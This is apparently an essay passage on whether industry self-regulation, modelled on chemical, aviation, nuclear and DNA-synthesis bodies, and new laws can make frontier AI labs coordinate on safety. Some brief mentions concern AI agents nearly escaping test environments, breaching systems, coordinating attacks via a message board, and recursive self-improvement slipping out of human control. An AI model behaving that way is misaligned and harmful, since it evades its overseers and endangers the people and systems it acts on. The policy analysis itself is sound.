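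The industry's trade association responded in October 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices but did not say how far a company had to cut its pollution. King and Lenox point out that using less office paper could satisfy the requirement to keep reducing waste. Each company graded its own progress. A board member of the association called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

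King and Lenox tested whether members became cleaner by using the toxic emissions that 3,606 plants had reported to the government between 1987 and 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by how poisonous they were, then estimated what a plant of a given size and type would normally emit each year. For example, if a paint factory with 200 workers would normally emit 50 units but emitted 60, it would count as dirty, even if a far larger factory emitted 500.

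Companies that polluted more than others of their type were more likely to join, and members improved no faster than non-members. In one kind of statistical model, members improved more slowly. That difference was no longer significant when King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies, but few companies joined or left during the study, so that test was not very informative. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully advertise its progress even though companies outside the programme had done at least as well.

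A company might join Responsible Care because it finds pollution hard to reduce, which would make the programme look worse than it is. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to correct for this by using conditions at a company's other plants to predict whether it would join. For example, local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might lead Dow to join, but would not directly change what a Dow plant in Louisiana emits. An early version of the study found no reduction in pollution per employee. The version published in 2013 found that membership increased a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent. The exact figure is doubtful because the results changed with the data and method, but neither version found that the programme made plants cleaner on average.

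In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, the same two researchers (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a fall of 69.3 per cent. When they matched members with similar non-members, the estimate was only 0.66, which would be a fall of about 15 per cent if the accident rate without the programme was the same in both cases.

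Companies have a stronger self-interest in preventing accidents than in reducing routine pollution, because an explosion destroys their equipment and makes the news, while most of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people. The American Chemistry Council, as the trade association is now called, says its members' employee safety record is almost three times better than that of the chemical industry overall. This raw comparison does not show that the programme caused the difference.

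Responsible Care more clearly succeeded in protecting the industry's reputation. Barnett and King found that once it began, an average accident had a negligible effect on other companies' share prices. This was because investors reacted less strongly to accidents at member companies, which helped non-members as much as members. Barnett and King think that plant tours, openness with neighbours and quick joint responses to accidents may have reassured people. King and Lenox warn that a trade association can protect its members by changing how people see a problem instead of solving it.

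Outside certification, which the association made compulsory from 2005, does not seem to have helped much. A study of 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 found no discernible effect on emissions (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019, *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*). Another study, of 1,136 plants, found no significant effect on accidents, though accidents are rare enough that it could have missed a small improvement (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018, *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*). The certifiers mainly checked whether companies had proper management systems, and a factory can follow all its procedures and still pollute. The White House Accord could have the same weakness, because its auditors also assess controls rather than results.

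### Why pilots report their mistakes to NASA

After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a presidential commission listed aviation and chemicals among the dangerous industries that had become safer through peer organisations, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*. The studies of Responsible Care give that claim only limited support. Aviation also uses a different method that does not require airlines to judge each other.

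In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly hit the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting scheme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over the reports and created the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

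Suppose a pilot misunderstands an instruction and flies 1,000 feet too low. She sends NASA a report within ten days. NASA's analysts may call her for details. They then remove anything that identifies her and return the date-stamped part of the form with her name on it. If the FAA learns of the mistake some other way, it can still record a violation, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence as long as she shows that she reported in time. This protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, or pilots whom the FAA has found in violation within the past five years. NASA puts many of the anonymous reports in a public database and sends alerts about urgent dangers.

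NASA can receive these reports because it neither punishes pilots nor competes with airlines. A United pilot can report a confusing chart without giving TWA information to use against United. The FAA loses the chance to punish some honest mistakes, but it learns about a chart that could mislead hundreds of other crews. It can still punish a reckless pilot if it has evidence from another source.

Reporting is voluntary, so the number of reports doesn't measure how often pilots make mistakes. Flying has also become safer for many other reasons, including better engines and cockpit alarms that warn of high ground. The reporting system's value is easier to see in particular cases, such as when several crews report the same misleading chart and the authorities correct it.

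A similar system for AI would let an engineer report, without the lab's permission, that an agent had nearly escaped its test environment. The recipient would need technical skill and no power to punish, and the British and American testing institutes already meet both conditions. Anonymity would be harder than in aviation, because there are hundreds of thousands of American pilots but only a few frontier labs, and readers might guess which lab a report came from. The recipient could wait and combine several incidents before publishing, but would have to warn other labs immediately about an urgent danger. The FAA's promise of leniency also matters to pilots because they could lose their licences, and a similar promise is worth much less to a lab or engineer who faces no penalty.

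### DNA companies that screen their customers

In 2009, five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agree to screen orders by comparing the requested DNA with known dangerous sequences and checking who the customer is. Trained staff examine suspicious orders.

Companies outside the consortium can avoid the cost of screening orders. If screening costs $5 an order, it adds 1 per cent to the price of a $500 gene but 10 per cent to the price of a $50 gene, so members' disadvantage grows as DNA gets cheaper.

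The consortium has said that its members have about 80 per cent of the world's gene synthesis capacity. That is a large share for a voluntary group, but outsiders cannot easily check the figure. It also overstates the protection, because someone planning an attack could look for a supplier that does not screen.

Screening by the other companies is imperfect too. In an FBI-approved test, MIT researchers placed disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus with 38 suppliers, and 36 filled them. Selling the fragments was legal, so the result reflects weak rules as well as weak screening. In 2025, a team led by Microsoft scientists reported that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that screening software often missed them. Before publishing, the team worked privately with software suppliers on a fix, and the updated software caught about 97 per cent of the designs most likely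 to work.

Nobody has compared what members and non-members let through over many years, as researchers did with chemical emissions. The absence of known attacks is weak evidence that the standards work, because few people have both the skill and the wish to carry one out.

Governments can reduce the competitive disadvantage of screening DNA orders by refusing to buy from companies that do not screen. In 2024 the US government announced such a rule for research it funds, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. A purchasing rule would also suit AI, since governments are important customers of the labs, but it would not affect suppliers that sell only to private buyers.

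### Which conditions do AI labs meet?

Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, discusses three obstacles to self-regulation. Poor performers may join to improve their image, members may not do what they promised, and outsiders may benefit without sharing the cost. Four conditions seem to make these problems easier to overcome:

- There are few firms, so that each can watch the others and no important one stays outside.
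- The firms share a reputation, so that each has a reason to care about the others' accidents.
- Outsiders can measure performance, so that a firm cannot pass off paperwork as safety.
- A public authority can punish a firm that ignores its peers.

Frontier labs meet the first condition. They are few enough that their chief executives could meet in one room, where evaluators could report on each lab as INPO does. The Frontier Model Forum already brings several of the companies together. But the DNA industry shows that a small group can achieve only so much when dangerous customers can go elsewhere. Developers slightly behind the frontier may therefore matter as much as the frontier labs.

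The labs also share a reputation to some extent, because an attack by one company's agents increases pressure for rules on all of them. The chemical industry shows that a shared reputation can give companies a reason to improve public relations instead of safety. An insurance pool like the nuclear industry's would give labs a more direct reason to inspect each other. If five labs split the cost of accidents equally, each would pay a fifth of the damage the others caused, but also only a fifth of the damage it caused itself. The pool would therefore have to charge careless labs more.

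Performance is much harder to measure in AI. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because the law made plants report their emissions, and they say a similar study would be almost impossible in many industries. A count of AI incidents depends on what each lab notices and chooses to call an incident. Labs could agree on a definition and report incidents per million agent tasks, since a lab that runs ten times as many agents will probably have more incidents. An evaluator would need to check the logs, because otherwise the lab with the worst monitoring would appear safest.

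Public sanctions are also weak in most places. The European Union can order a developer to withdraw a model, but no American agency has power over frontier models comparable to the NRC's power over reactors. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation may need punishment by "informed outsiders", people who understand a company well enough to judge its performance and are independent enough to act. For reactors, INPO supplied much of the information and the NRC had the power to act on it. AI evaluators are beginning to get the information, but most have no authority they can turn to when a lab ignores them.

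### Where the comparison breaks down

Nuclear companies had little to lose by helping each other because they hardly competed. In the 1980s most American utilities sold electricity to customers in their own area at prices approved by regulators, so a utility did not lose customers by teaching another how to prevent shutdowns.

Later experience suggests that competition does not always make reactors less safe. The economist Catherine Hausman found that safety at American reactors did not get worse, and may have improved, after they were sold to companies that competed in electricity markets. This is encouraging, but it may not apply to AI labs. A well-run reactor is both safer and more profitable, while labs often have to choose between testing a model for longer and releasing it sooner.

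Oil companies are a closer parallel to AI labs because they compete more directly. In *Safety is not proprietary*, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling argued that the industry had to transform its own safety culture. The commission's co-chair, Bill Reilly, told reporters that any body modelled on INPO would supplement strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal. The industry founded a Center for Offshore Safety in 2011, but placed it within its main trade association, which also lobbies against regulation. Labs could avoid that conflict of interest by keeping any joint inspectors separate from their lobbyists.

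A utility cannot gain a permanent lead over its rivals by skipping maintenance. But if an AI lab believes that its next model could give it such a lead, a bad ranking among its peers or a higher insurance premium will not worry it much.

AI also changes faster than the other technologies. INPO's inspectors could spend years learning what a well-run reactor looked like because reactors changed little. DNA companies have already had to update their software because of new AI tools, and AI labs may need new tests for each generation of models. A common standard for AI would need a rule for who can change the tests between formal reviews, or labs could keep complying long after the tests had stopped detecting the main dangers.

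Cooperation is also harder between rivals from different countries, though the nuclear industry has had some success with it. In 1989, three years after the Chernobyl disaster, nuclear operators from both sides of the Cold War founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which sends foreign experts to review its members' plants. However, Soviet and American operators did not compete for customers, and the inspectors did not need to see anything of military value. American and Chinese AI labs compete with each other, and their most capable models have military uses, so they could more easily start by exchanging incident reports, with the technical secrets removed, than by letting in each other's inspectors.

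## Would binding law replace trust between labs or support it?

A law can make a lab test its models whether or not the lab trusts its rivals. Some researchers think compulsion has drawbacks, because people get less credit for cooperation they cannot avoid and may do only what the rule requires. Others have found that firm rules and good relationships go together. The dispute matters for AI because no law can list everything a careful lab should do, and labs will have to rely on each other for the rest.

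### Does control weaken goodwill?

Malhotra and Murnighan's *The Effects of Contracts on Interpersonal Trust* (2002) reports two laboratory experiments in which people decided how far to trust a partner, with or without a contract. Binding contracts produced cooperation, but people credited the contract rather than the partner, and trust suffered when binding contracts were no longer available. Non-binding contracts, which a partner could break without penalty, did more to build trust, because people who saw a partner keep one concluded that the partner was trustworthy.

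Suppose a law makes every lab wait 60 days before a certain step, and Congress repeals it after five years. The labs would have learned little about which rivals would wait voluntarily.

Falk and Kosfeld (2006) found a more direct cost in *The Hidden Costs of Control*. An agent had 120 points and could give any number of them to a principal, who received double the amount. The principal could first impose a minimum gift. A minimum of 10 cut the average gift from about 23 points to about 17.5, so the principal earned about 35 points instead of 46. A minimum of 5 did even more harm, cutting the average gift from about 25 points to about 12. A minimum of 20 made little difference, because it secured most of what agents would have given freely. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012) repeated the experiment and also found hidden costs, but these were usually too small to leave the principal worse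 off.

*Do Formal Contracts and Relational Governance Function as Substitutes or Complements?* (Poppo and Zenger, 2002) used a survey about information services that companies bought from outside suppliers. Managers with more detailed contracts also reported more trust and openness with the supplier, and the combination was associated with better results. The survey can't show whether the contracts or the trust came first, because companies that already get on well may find it easier to write a detailed contract.

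This third setting is the closest to AI labs, since it involves organisations with lawyers, large sums and continuing relationships. But a supplier wants its customer to do well, while a rival lab may not want its competitors to. Public law also differs from all three settings because the government imposes it, rather than the partner. In Falk and Kosfeld's experiment, many agents took the minimum their principal imposed as a sign of distrust. A law covering the whole industry gives a lab no such reason to think its competitors distrust it.

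The hidden harm of a legal minimum is more likely to appear inside a lab, where engineers who used to test a model until they were satisfied may stop when the compliance department says they have done enough. The experiment suggests that a very low minimum would be the worst kind, because labs could stop once they met it, and meeting it would not make their models much safer.

Law can also make trust useful where it was useless before. An expected penalty between 1 and 2 turns the earlier prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, and a larger one makes trust unnecessary. If the regulator catches one breach in four, a fine between 4 and 8 creates the stag hunt, and a fine above 8 makes trust unnecessary.

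### Punishing only broken promises

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2022) examine a middle course in *Voluntary Safety Commitments Provide an Escape from Over-Regulation in AI Development*. In their model, teams choose whether to promise safety, and those that break a promise face a sanction.

The model builds on the race in *To regulate or not*, where two teams compete for a prize. A careless team works *s* times as fast as a careful one, but with probability *p* a disaster wipes out its winnings. The model averages winnings over the length of the race, so finishing sooner is worth more. If we ignore small gains and losses during the race and count the prize as 1 for a careful team that wins alone, two careful teams get 1/2 each, and two careless teams get (1 − *p*)*s*/2 each. A careless team that faces a careful one gets (1 − *p*)*s*, and the careful team gets nothing.

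Two careful teams do better than two careless ones if the risk *p* is greater than 1 − 1/*s*. But a team that is equally likely to meet a careful or a careless rival averages 1/4 by being careful and 3(1 − *p*)*s*/4 by being careless, so it does better by being careful only if *p* is greater than 1 − 1/(3*s*). If carelessness makes a team 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. Between the two thresholds, both teams would gain from a rule that made them careful. Below 33 per cent, the rule would leave them worse off. At a 20 per cent risk, for example, two careless teams get 0.6 each, while two careful teams get 0.5. Han and colleagues call punishing haste in such cases over-regulation.

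Voluntary promises avoid this because teams can choose to make them only when care is worth the delay. At a 50 per cent risk, two teams that keep a promise get 0.5 each, while a team that breaks it alone gets 0.75, so an expected sanction of more than 0.25 is enough to deter the breach. Han and colleagues find that promises backed by sanctions lead to good outcomes in every short-race scenario they consider, whether other teams or an institution impose the sanctions.

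As with the deposits discussed earlier, the sanction has to be larger if some breaches stay hidden. It also must not be too great a burden on whoever imposes it, and it cannot deter a team that never made a promise. The model's most important limitation for AI is that, after a disaster, the careless team loses its own winnings but no one else is harmed. If a disaster also harms the public, two labs may prefer to hurry when everyone else would want them to be careful. Voluntary promises do not solve that problem, since neither lab has a reason to make one.

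The White House Accord contains promises but no sanctions. California's law comes closer to combining the two, because it penalises a large developer for breaking a safety framework that the developer wrote itself.

### Promises that are already legal duties

According to Amodei, Anthropic supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois in 2025 and early 2026. The table compares the California and New York laws with the European Union's AI Act.

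| Law | Main duties for the largest developers | Start |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new frontier model, and report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish safety protocols and report safety incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
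| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce severe risks, secure the model and report serious incidents | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |

The Illinois law, SB 315, is also a transparency measure. These laws mostly turn promises to publish and report into legal duties. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its report. A large developer in California that did the same with a new frontier model would now probably be breaking the law. But none of the three American laws requires a lab to wait for its rivals or slow down.

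The laws are new and largely untested, and the first difficulties are over what they require. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* states that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a code distribution service. OpenAI has also not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about the breach of an Australian health portal. LawAI thinks legal uncertainty may be part of the reason, because the duty to report depends on how the Act defines a serious incident. The definition covers deaths, serious damage to property and disruption of critical infrastructure, so a company could argue that it excludes a break-in with no such result. The EU's voluntary code of practice is clearer because it specifically calls for companies to report serious cybersecurity breaches, normally within five days.

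A lab can also satisfy a law with a document that matters less than its real policy. Mowshowitz points out on thezvi that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its own safety policy. This is legal, and the voluntary policy may promise more. But California can enforce only the compliance framework, so rivals who want to know what Anthropic must do should read that.

### What the labs proposed on 30 November 2026

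In June 2026, Amodei wrote that the time had come to go beyond transparency. He wanted rules like those of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with compulsory testing and an agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. In his essay of 30 November, Amodei set out five principles for legislation:

- A lab would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, as well as before releasing it, and disclose serious incidents publicly.
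- Government agencies or licensed organisations would test models for dangers such as biological attacks, hacking and loss of control. The government could block a model's training or use.
- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators, who could be officials or licensed private assessors.
- A lab would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve future models. The agency in charge could lengthen the wait.
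- Above set levels of capability, the agency would block a model unless the lab had matching safeguards.

The fourth principle is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems and people can't keep up. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, notes that the fifth principle would also cover models that pose no imminent risk. The fifth principle would also give a central role to CAISI, the American testing institute, which currently has no power to stop a release.

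InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei welcomed voluntary efforts such as the Accord but wanted a law because, he argued, a single company backing out would be enough to endanger the public. He wants federal law to set minimum requirements that states can add to. A company that followed the rules would still be liable for harm it carelessly caused.

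A few hours later, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's memo *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed setting evolving limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities and having labs demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each new threshold. They justified this by saying that OpenAI increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other labs meet comparable standards, and that its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

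The memo proposes a measure for the limits but does not say who would enforce them. The measure, perplexity, shows how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of 1/8 and the one after that 1/2, its perplexity over the two words is the square root of 8 × 2, or 4. This means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely words each time.

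Perplexity has serious weaknesses as a shared speed limit. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that labs' figures are hard to compare and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A lab could keep its perplexity just above the limit and still make its model much more capable. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published figures, which come from its internal code. But OpenAI proposes using other evaluations too, and an embedded evaluator could run the same test at each lab.

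Google DeepMind and Microsoft were less specific. An Axios article republished by Ya Libnan reports that Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, said there was "no path forward without regulation". That summer, Hassabis had proposed in more detail a body like FINRA, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves under government supervision. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) noted in July that he, Altman and Amodei agreed in writing that frontier AI needed regulation. Of the November proposals, only Amodei's would clearly let a public body stop his own company's training run.

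### Why would a company ask for rules?

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the labs in July as afraid to slow down alone. A law that made them all wait would remove both that fear and the antitrust problem.

The same law might protect large labs from small ones. David Sacks calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture because it imposes "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", while small companies with many customised models could not. If compliance costs $10 million a year, it takes 0.05 per cent of the revenue of a lab that earns $20 billion and 20 per cent of the revenue of a start-up that earns $50 million. In Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), Sacks also compares compulsory testing before release to queuing for an American driving licence, and predicts that China would win while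 testing delayed American models.

David Sacks's most specific complaint is about a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, which treats any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations as a frontier model. He puts today's leading models at about 10²⁷, a hundred times as much, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. He accepts that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

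Sacks has a point about the number. A chip that does 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second would need about 2.8 million hours to do 10²⁵ of them. At $2 an hour, that would cost less than $6 million, which many start-ups could afford. Reaching 10²⁷ would cost about $560 million. Amodei replies that Anthropic has never intended to burden small companies, and that the rules it supports apply entirely or mainly to frontier companies.

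A law can avoid much of this problem by covering companies instead of models. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue for rules aimed at large developers, partly because limits based on training compute quickly go out of date. California combines the two approaches, since its main duties apply only to developers that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. But small developers can be dangerous too, especially if anyone can download their models and remove the safeguards. A law that exempts small developers should at least cover any model that fails a test for the most serious dangers.

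Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI agrees with much of Amodei's essay but accuses Anthropic's lobbyists of promoting only one federal bill, the October draft. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, the draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block models only when they threatened imminent catastrophe. Both terms conflict with what Amodei asked for six weeks later.

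Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, said the draft translated earlier proposals into legal language and left out some of what the company wanted, partly because the ideas on pacing were too new. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that a company circulates a bill to show what it is asking for, even if it would prefer something stronger. To settle the matter fairly, Bullock suggests that someone write the bill the essay describes and that Anthropic then say publicly whether it supports it.

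### A ban, or no new law

Some legislators think Amodei's plan is much too weak. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellect and pause advanced development until Congress passes comprehensive rules. "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control," Casar wrote after Amodei's essay appeared. Sanders sent a letter to Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg telling them to stand by their words and reminding them that OpenAI had once said it would halt development at a critical level of danger if it lacked strong safeguards.

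A ban has one advantage over a waiting period in that it reduces the reward for cheating. A lab that cheated could not legally sell what it built, whereas a waiting period only delays the reward. Amodei rejects a pause because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that companies can build it safely.

Some safety researchers also doubt the middle course would work. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI thinks the waiting periods would still let the industry get dangerously close to full self-improvement. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that regulators do not know how to judge a model's future dangers reliably. If they are right, official approval could create unearned trust. That is a good reason for an agency to publish how uncertain its judgments are, and for a law to require some delay even after a model passes its tests.

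The Trump administration has preferred self-policing under the Accord. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown after Amodei's September essay and said that "whoever wins AI wins". Trump's argument for mild rules is that strict ones would let China catch up.

His administration has still restricted models when it wanted to. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, describe how the Commerce Department used export controls in June to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. Both restrictions ended within weeks, after informal negotiations. Such interventions can stop a dangerous release quickly, but they do little to build trust between labs, because a rival cannot tell what the restricted company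 agreed to or whether it would receive the same treatment.

Legislation may become more likely in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. Stanton reports that their leaders have joined calls for an AI bill but that the White House may not welcome one. If Trump vetoed a bill, Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each house to override him.

### Where no common law applies

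An American law would not bind a laboratory in Beijing. The EU's AI Act reaches further than most laws because it covers foreign developers that sell their models in Europe. But a developer that stays out of the European market can ignore it, and the Act exempts systems used only for military purposes. China has its own rules, including security checks before many public AI services can launch, but they were not designed to address American concerns about recursive self-improvement.

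The United States and China share no court or regulator, so they have to depend mainly on reciprocity. The third step in Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) is to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible, with careful attention to verification. He also wants the United States to block exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to stop remote access from China to data centres. He thinks a larger American lead would give the labs room to be careful. China's state-run Global Times called the September essay an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and exclude China from global governance. Each side can read the other's caution as a tactic, which makes verification harder.

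After President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States announced a channel with China for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which China calls an AI dialogue. The next exchange was due by November. Such a channel can prevent a panic if an American AI agent attacks a Chinese hospital by mistake, but it does not oblige either country's labs to test or delay a model.

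Hostile governments have made narrow agreements before. In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. In 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Both agreements served each side's interest in avoiding a war by mistake, and neither required sharing weapon designs.

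*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) examines whether cooperation on different kinds of safety research would speed up dangerous abilities, expose secrets or give one side a chance to do harm. It concludes that verification methods and shared protocols may be the most suitable areas. For example, engineers from two rival countries could work out how to prove that a data centre had stayed below an agreed limit, and test the method on an old model that neither side minds exposing.

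Other safety topics are riskier to share. Tests for biological weapons can reveal which steps an attacker would find hardest. Research on making models follow instructions also makes them more useful. For example, training on human feedback helped turn language models into popular chatbots. Reports of accidents fall in between. A warning that agents used a shared message board to coordinate an attack would help the other country's labs watch for the same thing, and it need not include the code.

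Domestic law could make later promises between the United States and China more believable. If Congress required every American lab to admit licensed evaluators and wait before using a new model to build the next, Chinese officials could read the law and know that repealing it would take a public vote. They would still doubt whether the US government enforced it, as Americans would doubt a Chinese equivalent. Congress could reduce the risk of going first by providing for a longer waiting period if China adopted a similar one that inspectors could check.
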